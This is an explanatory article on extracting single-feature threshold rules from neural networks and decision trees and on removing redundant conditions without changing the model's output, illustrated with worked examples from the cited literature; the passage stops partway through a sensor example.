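# Rewriting neural networks and decision trees as single-feature threshold rules, and removing redundant thresholds without changing the model

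## Threshold rules and what it means to leave a model unchanged

Rule extraction is the rewriting of a trained machine-learning model as a list of if-then rules that people can read. For example, a bank might train a model that takes in an applicant's income, age and debts and returns a score. A rule extracted from it could be "if income is above 40,000 and debt is below 10,000, approve the loan." This is a threshold rule because each condition compares one feature of the applicant with a fixed number. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, partly to check models before relying on them and partly to find out which patterns in the data the predictions depend on.

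Rewriting a model as rules can go wrong in two ways. The rules may not compute what the model computes, or they may compute it exactly but be so numerous, and contain so many conditions that don't affect the outcome, that nobody can read them. A condition is redundant if deleting it doesn't change the output of the whole model, so removing redundant conditions shortens the rules without reducing accuracy.

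### Trees, networks and their conditions

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates this with an invented tree for diagnosing heart disease. The top test is based on the patient's resting electrocardiogram and has three outcomes, and one of the tests below it is whether cholesterol is above 200. Each outcome leads either to another test or to a leaf, which assigns a class such as "disease" or "okay". The sequence of outcomes from the top to a leaf is called a path. Each path is a rule whose conditions are the outcomes along it, joined by "and", and whose conclusion is the leaf's class. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree with 20 leaves becomes 20 rules that have no overlaps or gaps and give every input the same class as the tree.

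A feedforward neural network computes in layers instead. The input layer holds the features. Each unit in a later layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and 3 and bias −6 has a sum of −1 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so it outputs 0 and is off. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the sum is 1 and the unit is on. The last layer produces either a single score or one score per class, in which case the predicted class is usually the one with the highest score.

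That unit is on when 2x1 + 3x2 > 6. This is a weighted test, which compares a weighted sum of several features with a number. In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg call trees with such tests oblique. They call trees whose tests have the form x1 > k axis-parallel, because the boundary x1 = k is parallel to an axis on a plot of the data. A threshold condition is a weighted test in which every weight but one is zero.

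A third form is the M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, give the example "2 of {a, not b, c}", which is short for "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)". If the conditions are thresholds, an M-of-N rule expands into ordinary threshold rules without loss, but the expansion can be long, since "5 of 10" stands for 252 combinations.

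### The staircase

Training adjusts a hidden unit's weights to reduce the error, which seldom leaves only one of them nonzero. The boundaries between a network's classes therefore tend to be slanted relative to the axes. Threshold rules define boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so they can follow a slanted boundary only in steps. Murthy and his co-authors called this a "staircase-like structure", a phrase that *Proper decision trees* (2025) also uses.

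The cost is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let two features each range from 0 to 1, and let the model predict "yes" when x1 + x2 > 1. Cut the x1 axis into n strips of width 1/n. Within one strip the true boundary falls by 1/n, and a threshold rule has to replace it with a level line. Set that line at the midpoint. It then crosses the slanted boundary in the middle of the strip, and the two lines enclose two right-angled triangles whose short sides are 1/(2n) long. Each triangle has an area of 1/(8n²). Two triangles in each of n strips give a misclassified area of

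n × 2 × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n).

An error of 1% of the square takes 25 steps, and an error of 0.1% takes 250.

The first of the 25 rules is "if x1 is between 0 and 0.04 and x2 is above 0.98, then yes", and the second is "if x1 is between 0.04 and 0.08 and x2 is above 0.94, then yes". The upper limits on x1 are redundant because later rules have lower thresholds for x2. For example, an input with x2 above 0.94 and x1 beyond 0.08 already gets a "yes" from a later rule. Dropping all the upper limits reduces the list from 75 comparisons to 50 without changing any prediction, though there are still 25 rules.

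The same holds for curved boundaries, up to a constant. In the university course notes *Lecture 11*, Nowak (2009) divides the square into a k by k grid. A well-behaved boundary passes through at most Ck of the k² cells, where C does not depend on k. A tree that splits finely only near the boundary needs at most 8Ck leaves, and its error is of order 1/k.

The number of cells the boundary crosses grows exponentially with the number of features. With d features, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions and crosses on the order of k^(d−1) cells, while the error stays of order 1/k. At 25 divisions per feature, that means 25 cells for two features, 625 for three and 390,625 for five, up to a constant factor. These counts assume that the boundary depends on all the features. If three of the five have zero weight, the two-feature figure applies. Because of this growth, Li, Song and colleagues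 (2022) warn in their survey of combinations of networks and trees that axis-parallel trees extracted from a network may need an intractably large number of rules.

A single weighted test draws the slanted line exactly, but it is harder to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes axis-parallel splits as easy to interpret, though they may need a deeper tree. Murthy et al. concede in a footnote that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information, because each of its tests is more complex.

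### When exact threshold rules exist

With a single input feature x, a unit that tests wx + b > 0 is equivalent to the threshold rule x > −b/w when w is positive, or x < −b/w when w is negative. Later layers of ReLU units can add more thresholds on x, but only finitely many.

Discrete inputs also guarantee exact rules, because there are only finitely many inputs to describe. Craven works through a unit with five yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. It outputs "yes" when the total is above zero. Three rules describe it completely:

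- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

For the second rule, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The input x3 can only raise this total and x4 has no weight, so the answer is "yes" whatever their values. Without "not x5", the total could lie anywhere from −3 to 5 and the rule would fail, so that condition is not redundant. The three rules cover 8 of the 32 possible inputs and can be combined into one rule with an M-of-N condition: x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}. Although exact rules are guaranteed to exist, there may be many of them. With n yes-or-no features there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, since each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent. For 20 features, that is about 3.5 billion.

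A designer can also build the network so that its first layer compares each feature separately with fixed numbers and passes only the outcomes to later layers. The inputs to those layers are then discrete, so exact rules exist for the same reason as before. Processing features separately and adding up the results does not guarantee exact rules. If two features each contribute an amount that changes gradually with the feature's value, thresholds may describe each contribution exactly, but the line where the sum crosses zero can still be slanted.

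### Score, class and sampled agreement

"The rules match the model" can mean several things. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, uses a small network with one input that makes the differences visible. It computes

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

up to an outer ReLU that has no effect. The output is 0 for x below 0, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on.

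A score-preserving rewriting keeps the model's score the same for every input. Here it needs three rules: if x is at most 0, output 0; if x is between 0 and 1, output x; if x is at least 1, output 1. Passing 0 adds 1 to the slope of the output, and passing 1 subtracts 1. Suppose the network is used only to answer "yes" when the score is above 0.5. A class-preserving rewriting has to keep only that answer, so it can replace the three rules with the single rule "if x is above 0.5, then yes", which no longer gives the score.

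Both claims also depend on the input domain, the set of inputs over which the equality must hold. If x is a proportion, it always lies between 0 and 1. On that domain f(x) equals x, so both thresholds are redundant even for the score.

Exact equivalence requires every rule to be correct and the rules together to determine the output for every input in the domain. Wurm defines a rule as correct if its conclusion holds for all inputs that meet its conditions. Checking this over all inputs is hard in general (Wurm proves it co-NP-complete for ReLU networks), so most studies instead measure fidelity, the share of sampled inputs on which the rules and the model predict the same class.

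Fidelity depends on the sample of inputs as well as on the rules. The 25-step staircase has a fidelity of 99% if the inputs are spread evenly over the square. If they instead come from a thin band along the line x1 + x2 = 1, the same rules agree with the model only about half the time. The cases people argue about are often borderline, so rules with high average fidelity can still disagree with the model on many of them.

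### The first extraction methods

Researchers sort rule-extraction methods by what information they use from the network. Decompositional methods read rules off its internal weights and units, while pedagogical methods treat it as a black box and fit rules to its outputs. This division was in place by the 1990s, when there was already enough work to survey (*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, 1995), and papers such as *Bern2Edge* (2026) still begin their reviews with it.

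One of the earliest methods, by Saito and Nakano in 1988, searched through conjunctions of conditions and tested each on the network. According to Craven, they limited the number of conditions per rule to keep the search manageable, which could let through rules that were too general. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked unit by unit. They assumed every unit's activation is close to either 0 or 1, so an incoming link carries its full weight or nothing. Extracting rules then means searching for sets of links whose weights are certain to push the unit past its bias. The number of sets doubles with each added link, and even with limits on the search, this approach produced about 300 rules in each of their two biological problems.

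To address this, Towell and Shavlik grouped links with similar weights, gave every link in a group the average weight, discarded groups that never mattered, and readjusted the biases. Links with equal weights are interchangeable, so the result is naturally an M-of-N rule. In one small example, "3 of {B, C, D, not E}" replaces four conjunctions. However, averaging and discarding change the network, and Towell and Shavlik accept that the extracted rules will err in both directions, mostly because they leave out many small weights that have a combined effect. Their assumption that each unit's output is near 0 or 1 also suits the S-shaped activation functions of the time better than the ReLU, whose output has no upper limit.

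Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, made the network small before reading it. Their main example uses artificial records of people, who belong to Group A if they are under 40 with a salary of 50,000 to 100,000, or aged 40 to 59 with 75,000 to 125,000, or at least 60 with 25,000 to 75,000. The method runs as follows:

1. Cut each numeric feature into intervals, salary at multiples of 25,000 and age at multiples of ten, and train a network on the resulting 86 yes-or-no inputs.
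2. Delete weak links and retrain, repeatedly, as long as accuracy stays above 90%. This took the example from 386 links to 17, with three hidden units and seven inputs left.
3. Round the output of each hidden unit to two or three typical values. That leaves 18 combinations, few enough to list with the class each one produces.
4. Write rules from inputs to hidden values and from hidden values to classes, and substitute one set into the other.

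One of the resulting rules required an age of at least 60 and under 40. No record could satisfy it, so it was removed as redundant. That left four rules for Group A, with Group B as the default, compared with 18 from C4.5rules, a standard program that learns rules directly from data. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because all the true thresholds lie on the multiples chosen in advance, while C4.5rules had to find its cut-off points in the data and produced numbers like 98,469.

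Lu and his co-authors say their four rules are identical to the definition of Group A. Apart from boundary values such as an age of exactly 60, this is true within the domain of their data but not outside it. The rules mention commission, which in these records is zero exactly when salary is at least 75,000. Someone aged 45 with a salary of 60,000 and no commission therefore cannot occur in the data, but one of the rules would put that person in Group A and the definition would not. The link between salary and commission also makes another rule redundant. That rule covers people up to 40 with no commission and a salary below 100,000, which in these data means a salary from 75,000 to 100,000. Two of the other rules already cover everyone it describes.

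The method cannot proceed when a hidden unit still has too many inputs after pruning. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) trains a new, smaller network to predict the unit's few typical values, prunes that network, and repeats the process until every unit has few enough inputs to describe. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), even recent decompositional methods typically work only on very small networks.

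Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN is the classic pedagogical method. It grows a decision tree with M-of-N tests, taking the class of every example from the network. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data near the leaves. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and runs them through the network, so that at least 1,000 examples stand behind each test. It always expands the node with the largest value of

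reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. Effort thus goes where the tree and the network disagree most often. In the experiments the authors stopped at 15 tests. They compared the trees with those that C4.5, the tree-learning program behind C4.5rules, grew from the data alone.

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN | Symbols in tests, C4.5 / TREPAN |
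|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 20.8 |

A tree extracted from a network can predict well without describing the network accurately. On the promoter DNA data, the tree classifies 87.6% of test examples correctly but agrees with the network on only 85.7%, so its prediction differs from the network's on about one example in seven.

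The last two columns are indirect measures of readability, which Craven and Shavlik call "problematic to measure". Most later work also relies on counts, usually of rules and of conditions per rule. Different counts can rank the same trees differently. TREPAN's trees have fewer tests than C4.5's on all four problems, but an M-of-N test lists N conditions, and the TREPAN trees contain more symbols on three of the four. Craven and Shavlik concluded from the symbol counts, without asking any readers, that the two kinds of tree are equally comprehensible.

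## A one-input network: from sixteen branches to five

A network built from ReLU-type units can be rewritten exactly, without retraining or sampling, unlike with the extraction methods of the 1990s. With one input x, the network becomes a set of threshold rules, and the conversion is short enough to follow by hand.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses a network of this kind, trained to learn y = x² from 5,000 evenly spaced values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. The network has two hidden layers, with units labeled here as A and B in the first and C and D in the second, and one output unit that adds up its inputs. All four hidden units use the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative sums by a small factor, here 0.3.

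### Effective weights

A leaky ReLU multiplies its sum by 1 or by 0.3, depending on the sum's sign. As long as x stays on one side of the point where the sign changes, the factor is constant, and later layers can absorb it into their weights.

Write A's sum as w_A x + b_A and its factor as s_A. Then A passes s_A(w_A x + b_A) to the next layer, and B does the same with its own numbers. If C gives these two inputs the weights v_A and v_B and adds a bias b_C, its sum is

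(v_A s_A w_A + v_B s_B w_B) x + (v_A s_A b_A + v_B s_B b_B + b_C).

The first bracket is C's effective weight and the second is its effective bias. C's sum changes sign where x equals minus the effective bias divided by the effective weight, so for given factors of A and B, checking whether the sum is positive is the same as comparing x with that number. If the effective weight is zero, the sum is constant and no comparison is needed. The same calculation works for D and for the output unit, whose effective weight and bias are the slope and intercept of the line that the network computes for those values of x.

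Aytekin states this for networks of any depth. Multiplying each layer's weight matrix by the factors of the layer before it, and then multiplying the results together, gives a single matrix that acts directly on the input. The same method handles biases if each layer receives an extra input that always equals 1.

The argument works only if every straight piece of the activation function lies on a line through the origin, as both pieces of the leaky ReLU do. If an activation caps its output at 1, its slope above the cap is 0. Multiplying the sum by 0 would give 0 instead of 1, so the conversion must also add a constant. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier conversions for omitting such offsets or the bias terms, or for lacking a practical implementation. The offsets make no difference to Aytekin's toy network.

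### Sixteen leaves

The decision tree has one level of tests for each hidden unit, in the order A, B, C, D. A's sum is positive when x < −1.16, and B's is positive when x < 0.32. These two thresholds are the same everywhere in the tree because A and B take only x as input. C and D have four thresholds each, one for each combination of factors that A and B can have.

| Outcome for A and B | Factors of A, B | C's sum, rescaled | Threshold for C | Threshold for D |
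|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ −1.16 and x ≥ 0.32 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.342x − 0.342 | 1 | −0.1 |
| x ≥ −1.16 and x < 0.32 | 0.3, 1 | 1.042x − 0.566 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| x < −1.16 and x ≥ 0.32 | 1, 0.3 | 0.440x − 0.229 | 0.52 | −0.7 |
| x < −1.16 and x < 0.32 | 1, 1 | 1.140x − 0.453 | 0.39 | −0.38 |

The thresholds come from Aytekin's tree. The paper does not list the weights, so the sums for C are a reconstruction from the thresholds, using the formula

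0.14 s_A (x + 1.16) + s_B (x − 0.32) − 0.295.

Multiplying a sum by a positive number does not move the point where it crosses zero, so the overall scale is arbitrary. The formula reproduces all four of C's thresholds to within 0.01 and explains why they differ. In the top two rows, for example, C's sum rises by 1.042 per unit of x when B's factor is 1 and reaches zero at x = 0.54. When B's factor is 0.3, the sum rises by only 0.342 per unit and reaches zero at x = 1.

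Each path through the tree passes four tests with two outcomes each, so the tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves. It gives exactly the network's output at every x, but it isn't yet a good explanation because many of its paths require combinations of outcomes that no x can satisfy.

### Deleting the branches that no input can reach

One row of the table requires x to be below −1.16 and at least 0.32. No number satisfies both, so the four leaves under it are dead. Finding all such cases takes only a record of which values of x are still possible at each point in the tree:

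1. Start at the top with the whole input domain, which can be the entire number line.
2. At each test, compare its threshold with the two ends of the current interval.
3. If the threshold lies inside the interval, keep the test and split the interval there, with one part for each branch.
4. If it lies outside, all the remaining values of x give the same outcome. Delete the test and the branch for the other outcome, and carry the interval unchanged into the branch that survives.

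Aytekin gives the example of testing x < 0.32 after x < −1.16 already holds. Any x below −1.16 is also below 0.32, so the test always succeeds. The branch for x ≥ 0.32 can therefore be removed, and the path keeps only the stricter condition, x < −1.16. The next two thresholds on that path, 0.39 and −0.38, also lie above −1.16, so the eight leaves on this side of the tree reduce to one.

On the other side, x is at least −1.16. The threshold 0.32 lies inside this interval, so the test stays and splits it. Between −1.16 and 0.32, D's threshold of 0.11 is in range but C's threshold of 0.54 is not, so this part has two leaves. Above 0.32, C's threshold of 1 is in range but D's threshold of −0.1 is not, so this part also has two leaves.

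| Values of x | Output | Change in slope on entering |
|---|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | +2.67 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | +3.37 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | −1.82 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | +2.92 |

Five of the sixteen leaves remain, and the score is unchanged for every x. A unit remains in the network after its test is deleted. When x is below −1.16, for example, B still multiplies its sum by 1 and passes the result on, and the line −3.67x − 3.22 already includes that effect. Either of two neighboring rules can cover the threshold between them, because the network's output is continuous, so both lines give the same value there (up to the rounding of the printed figures).

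At least seven of the sixteen leaves are unreachable for any choice of weights. The two thresholds from A and B cut the number line into at most three intervals. Within each interval, the sums computed by C and D are straight lines that each cross zero at most once, so C and D together add at most two cuts. That allows at most three leaves per interval and nine in all.

### Adding up the changes in slope

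The five rules can also take the form of a single sum. Its building block is the hinge max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the threshold t and then rises with a slope of 1. Start with the line for the lowest values of x, and add one hinge for each threshold, multiplied by the change in slope there:

f(x) = −3.67x − 3.22 + 2.67 max(0, x + 1.16) + 3.37 max(0, x − 0.11) − 1.82 max(0, x − 0.32) + 2.92 max(0, x − 1).

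This formula is a derivation from the rounded figures in Aytekin's tree and does not appear in the paper. Two points serve as a check:

- At x = 0.5, the line gives −5.055 and the hinges at −1.16, 0.11 and 0.32 add 4.432, 1.314 and −0.328. The total is 0.363, and the rule for 0.32 to 1 gives 0.365.
- At x = 2, the line gives −10.56 and the four hinges add 8.437, 6.369, −3.058 and 2.92. The total is 4.108, and the rule for x above 1 gives 4.11.

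The small differences come from rounding to two decimals.

Each threshold appears once in the hinge sum, with a single number for its total effect on the slope, which may combine the effects of several units. In a network with one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU units, each unit contributes v max(0, wx + b) to the output. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2020) describes such a unit by its threshold −b/w, the slope wv it contributes while it is on, and the side of the threshold where it is on. Whichever side that is, the unit changes the output's slope by |w|v as x increases past the threshold.

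If two units share a threshold, their changes in slope add up. For example, 2 max(0, x − 1) switches on above 1 and 3 max(0, 1 − x) switches off there. The slope of their sum is −3 below 1 and +2 above it, a change of 5, so

2 max(0, x − 1) + 3 max(0, 1 − x) = 3 − 3x + 5 max(0, x − 1).

The two hinges are now one hinge and a straight line. In *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models*, Plonka, Riebe and Kolomoitsev (2022) turn this into an algorithm that rewrites every unit so that its hinge opens to the right, sorts the thresholds, and adds the coefficients wherever two thresholds coincide. A leaky ReLU with factor 0.3 needs a small adjustment, because it equals 0.3 times its weighted sum plus 0.7 times an ordinary ReLU of that sum.

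Plonka and her co-authors also extend the hinge sum to deeper networks. They prove that a second-layer threshold counts only if it falls inside the interval for which it was calculated. The same check removes dead branches from the tree. A first-layer threshold can affect the output through several paths, so its total effect is the sum of its effects along all of them.

The threshold at 0.32 in Aytekin's network is an example. B switches there, and both C and D take an input from B. With the rescaled sums from the table, C's part can be worked out in two steps:

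- At x = 1, C's factor goes from 0.3 to 1 while its sum has a slope of 0.342. The output's slope rises by 2.92, so C's output weight must be 2.92 / (0.7 × 0.342), or about 12.2.
- At x = 0.32, the slope of C's sum drops from 1.042 to 0.342. C passes on 0.3 of that drop, which lowers the output's slope by 0.3 × 0.7 × 12.2, or 2.56.

The same calculation for D gives an increase of 0.73. Together the two routes change the slope by −1.83, which matches the −1.82 in the hinge sum except for rounding.

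Effects along different routes can also cancel. If D's output weight were about 3.5 times as large, its effect at 0.32 would cancel C's. The output's slope would then stay the same at 0.32, even though B would still switch there. The interval check would miss this redundancy, because 0.32 lies inside the range that is still possible when the test is reached. The hinge sum would show it, because the threshold's coefficient would be zero. Plonka and her co-authors call a threshold active only if its coefficient is nonzero. In a network with one input, a threshold is needed to preserve the score exactly when its coefficient is nonzero.

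Aytekin later used similar bookkeeping in a network designed to produce single-feature rules. *LEURN* (2023) deletes any threshold outside the current limits and assigns its contribution to the earlier threshold that set the limit. Ensembles of trees produce comparable sums, with steps instead of hinges.

### What the five rules show about the network

The function x² is symmetric around zero, but the thresholds −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1 are not. Aytekin concludes from this that the network failed to learn the symmetry. The outputs confirm it, since the rules give 0.88 at x = −1 and 0.64 at x = 1, where both should be 1. The network's lowest output is about −0.23, near x = 0.11, although x² is never negative.

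Aytekin also points out that the two outer rules have no limit on one side, and says the network loses accuracy as x moves beyond −1.16 and 1. The large errors start farther out than that. At x = 2 the output is 4.11 instead of 4, and the error stays within about 0.4 up to the edges of the training data at −2.5 and 2.5. Beyond those edges, the straight lines grow more slowly than x², and at x = 10 the rule gives 31.87 instead of 100. Testing a few points outside the training range would also have revealed this, but the rule gives the output for every large x at once.

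To evaluate the network by hand at some x, a reader finds the row that applies to x and does one multiplication and one addition. By Aytekin's count, the tree takes an average of 2.6 comparisons (treating the five leaves as equally likely) and two arithmetic operations, while the network takes four comparisons and 16 operations. The tree stores 14 numbers (four thresholds, and a slope and an intercept for each leaf), and the network stores 13. Each number in the tree has a direct meaning, whereas a single weight in the network means little without the others.

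These five rules preserve the score. If the network were only used to decide whether x² is above 1, two conditions would be enough. Setting the output equal to 1 in the relevant rows gives "yes" when x is below −1.12 or above 1.10. Neither number is among the tree's four thresholds, because those mark where the slope changes, not where the score crosses a cut-off.

An accurate description of the network is also different from an efficient description of x². Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, propose comparing the number of straight pieces a network uses with the smallest number that would approximate the target equally well. This minimum is easy to calculate for x², because a straight line can approximate x² to within h²/8 over an interval of length h. Three equal pieces over the range from −2.5 to 2.5 therefore have a maximum error of 0.35,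 slightly less than the network's error with five pieces. The three pieces are a simpler and more accurate model of x², but they don't accurately describe the network's output.

### How many thresholds a one-input network can have

This example has four hidden units and four thresholds, but a network can have more thresholds than hidden units. For plain ReLU networks with one input, Plonka and her co-authors prove that the number of thresholds is at most the product of (n + 1) over all hidden layers, minus 1, where n is the number of units in a layer. A network with two layers of two units can therefore have up to 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 thresholds. In one of their worked examples, a network with two layers of three units has all 15 thresholds that the formula allows.

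Typical networks have far fewer thresholds than the upper limit. Kogan and his co-authors prove that ReLU networks with random weights and very wide layers have, on average, about as many thresholds as hidden units. Each unit in the first layer contributes exactly one. In later layers, a unit's sum crosses zero once on average over the whole number line, and almost all of these crossings create thresholds in the output. For two layers of 100 units, that suggests about 200 thresholds, compared with an upper limit of 10,200.

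Hanin and Rolnick (2019) had already found in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the average number of pieces along a line grows with the number of units, not exponentially with depth. Their analysis suggests that this still holds during training as long as the gradients and biases stay well behaved.

Specially chosen weights can behave very differently. The standard example is again x². Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts with a tooth-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A few ReLU units can compute it. Feeding its output back into the same function doubles the number of teeth, so applying the function m times produces a sawtooth with 2^(m−1) teeth. Subtracting suitable multiples of these sawtooth functions from x approximates x² with an error of 2^(−2m−2).

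After ten rounds, the error is about 0.00000024 and the approximation has 1,024 straight pieces. The network grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, m, while the number of pieces doubles with each round. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that a number of parameters proportional to J produces 2^J pieces.

No pruning method can shorten that list of 1,024 rules without changing the score. The slope increases at every threshold, so every threshold is active. Even when a network has only one input, an exact translation into rules can be far longer than the network itself.

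### Smooth activations and a second input

Aytekin's abstract claims more broadly that any neural network with any activation function has an exactly equivalent decision tree. But the construction depends on each unit having few possible factors. The slope of a smooth activation such as tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, changes continuously. Aytekin treats it as having infinitely many straight pieces, so even a single unit gives the tree infinitely many branches. He concedes that this "might not be a useful result" and suggests replacing the smooth function with a version made of a few pieces.

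That replacement gives a finite tree that is equivalent to the modified network but only approximates the original. Monke and her co-authors say this, and add that a close approximation may need too many pieces for the conversion to be feasible. In practice, then, the equivalence covers activations made of finitely many straight pieces.

The restriction applies to the score. A one-input tanh network that only has to output yes or no can still have a short, exact list of threshold rules if its score crosses the cut-off at only a few points. Finding those points exactly is harder because there is no longer a linear equation to solve in each leaf.

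Adding a second input causes a different problem, which appears in Aytekin's other toy example. The task is to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a common test problem called half-moons. The network again has layers of 2, 2 and 1 units with leaky ReLUs, and a final S-shaped function turns the output into a score between 0 and 1. That function never changes which of two sums is larger, so the tree can find the predicted class by testing the sum before the function is applied.

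The effective weights work as before, but each unit now has one for x and one for y. The test at the top of the tree is whether −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 is positive, or approximately whether 2x + y < 1.94. After Aytekin's pruning, the tree has 16 leaves and 15 tests, each using a weighted combination of x and y. It stores 39 numbers, compared with 15 for the network.

The tree still predicts the same class as the network everywhere. In a plot of its regions, Aytekin finds some that closely enclose the training points, some that extend without limit, and some that contain no training points. But the tree is no longer a set of threshold rules, and its redundant tests are harder to find. With one input, checking whether a threshold is still in range takes two comparisons. With two inputs, the points that can reach a test form a polygon, and we have to check whether a slanted line cuts through it.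 In *LEURN*, Aytekin gives this difficulty as one reason for designing a network that tests each feature separately.

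## Redundant conditions in a single decision tree

A decision tree that tests one feature at a time needs no conversion into threshold rules. However, its rules are often longer than necessary, because a path includes even tests that don't affect its outcome.

Take a small tree for loan applications. It rejects anyone with an income of 40,000 or less. Among the rest, it approves everyone with debt below 10,000, and it approves people with more debt only if their income is above 80,000. The tree has four paths:

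1. If income > 40,000 and debt < 10,000, approve.
2. If income > 40,000 and debt ≥ 10,000 and income > 80,000, approve.
3. If income > 40,000 and debt ≥ 10,000 and income ≤ 80,000, reject.
4. If income ≤ 40,000, reject.

Rule 2 could be shortened to "if income > 80,000, approve". The condition "income > 40,000" is redundant because any income above 80,000 is also above 40,000. The condition on debt excludes people with a high income and little debt, but rule 1 already approves them.

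### Local and global redundancy

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define two kinds of redundant condition for any set of if-then rules. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its rule, together with known constraints on the inputs, already implies it. It is globally redundant if deleting it would make the rule cover more inputs, but other rules with the same output already cover all of those inputs. They prove that every redundant condition is one of these two kinds. Deleting a condition adds exactly the inputs that violate it and meet the rest of the rule, so the deletion is harmless only if there are no such inputs or if other rules already give them the same output.

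A satisfiability (SAT) solver can check both. This is a program that either finds a combination of true and false values meeting a list of logical requirements or proves that none exists. Let c be the condition, R the rest of its rule, B the known constraints, and L₁ to L_z the other rules with the same output. The tests are:

- **Local:** B ∧ R ∧ ¬c has no solution.
- **Global:** B ∧ R ∧ ¬c has a solution, but B ∧ R ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬L₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬L_z does not.

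The constraints can include facts about the world, such as Siala and his co-authors' example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. They must also include facts about numbers, because the solver treats every comparison as a separate yes-or-no variable. Unless a constraint links "income > 80,000" to "income > 40,000", the solver allows impossible applicants who meet the first condition but not the second. The authors generate these links automatically by sorting the thresholds for each feature and connecting each one to the next.

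Applied to the loan rules, the tests give the following results. Rule 4 has only one condition, so there is nothing to shorten.

| Condition | Inputs that deleting it would add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: income > 40,000 | income ≤ 40,000, debt < 10,000 | needed, since rule 4 rejects them |
| Rule 1: debt < 10,000 | income > 40,000, debt ≥ 10,000 | needed, since rule 3 rejects some of them |
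| Rule 2: income > 40,000 | none | locally redundant |
| Rule 2: debt ≥ 10,000 | income > 80,000, debt < 10,000 | globally redundant, since rule 1 approves them |
| Rule 2: income > 80,000 | income from 40,000 to 80,000, debt ≥ 10,000 | needed, since rule 3 rejects them |
| Rule 3: income > 40,000 | income ≤ 40,000, debt ≥ 10,000 | globally redundant, since rule 4 rejects them |
| Rule 3: debt ≥ 10,000 | income from 40,000 to 80,000, debt < 10,000 | needed, since rule 1 approves them |
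| Rule 3: income ≤ 80,000 | income > 80,000, debt ≥ 10,000 | needed, since rule 2 approves them |

Removing three of the nine conditions leaves every applicant's decision unchanged. Which conditions are redundant depends on the input domain. If the bank only accepts applications from people who earn more than 40,000, rule 4 never applies, and "income > 40,000" becomes locally redundant in the other three rules.

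When no constraint links different features, a path can have a locally redundant condition only if it tests the same feature more than once. Such conditions can be found by tracking each feature's interval, as was done for the one-input network. Finding globally redundant conditions requires comparing the path with other paths.

### Why the order of removal matters

Two conditions can each be redundant while the other is present. In an example from Siala et al., people have a salary exactly when they are at least 18 under the constraints. A rule that requires both a salary and an age of at least 18 can drop either condition, but not both.

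This conflict arises only between conditions in the same rule. Deleting a redundant condition does not change which inputs each output covers overall, so the test results for other rules stay the same. But deleting a second condition from the same rule would add more inputs than it would have before the first deletion, and the other rules may not cover all of them.

The order can also affect how many rules are left. Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, and a tree reports a fault if some of them read above 50 and others do not. Four of its paths end in "fault":

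- x1 > 50 and x2 ≤ 50
- x1 ≤ 50 and x2 > 50
- x1 > 50 and x2 > 50 and x3 ≤ 50
- x1 ≤ 50 and x2 ≤ 50 and x3 > 50

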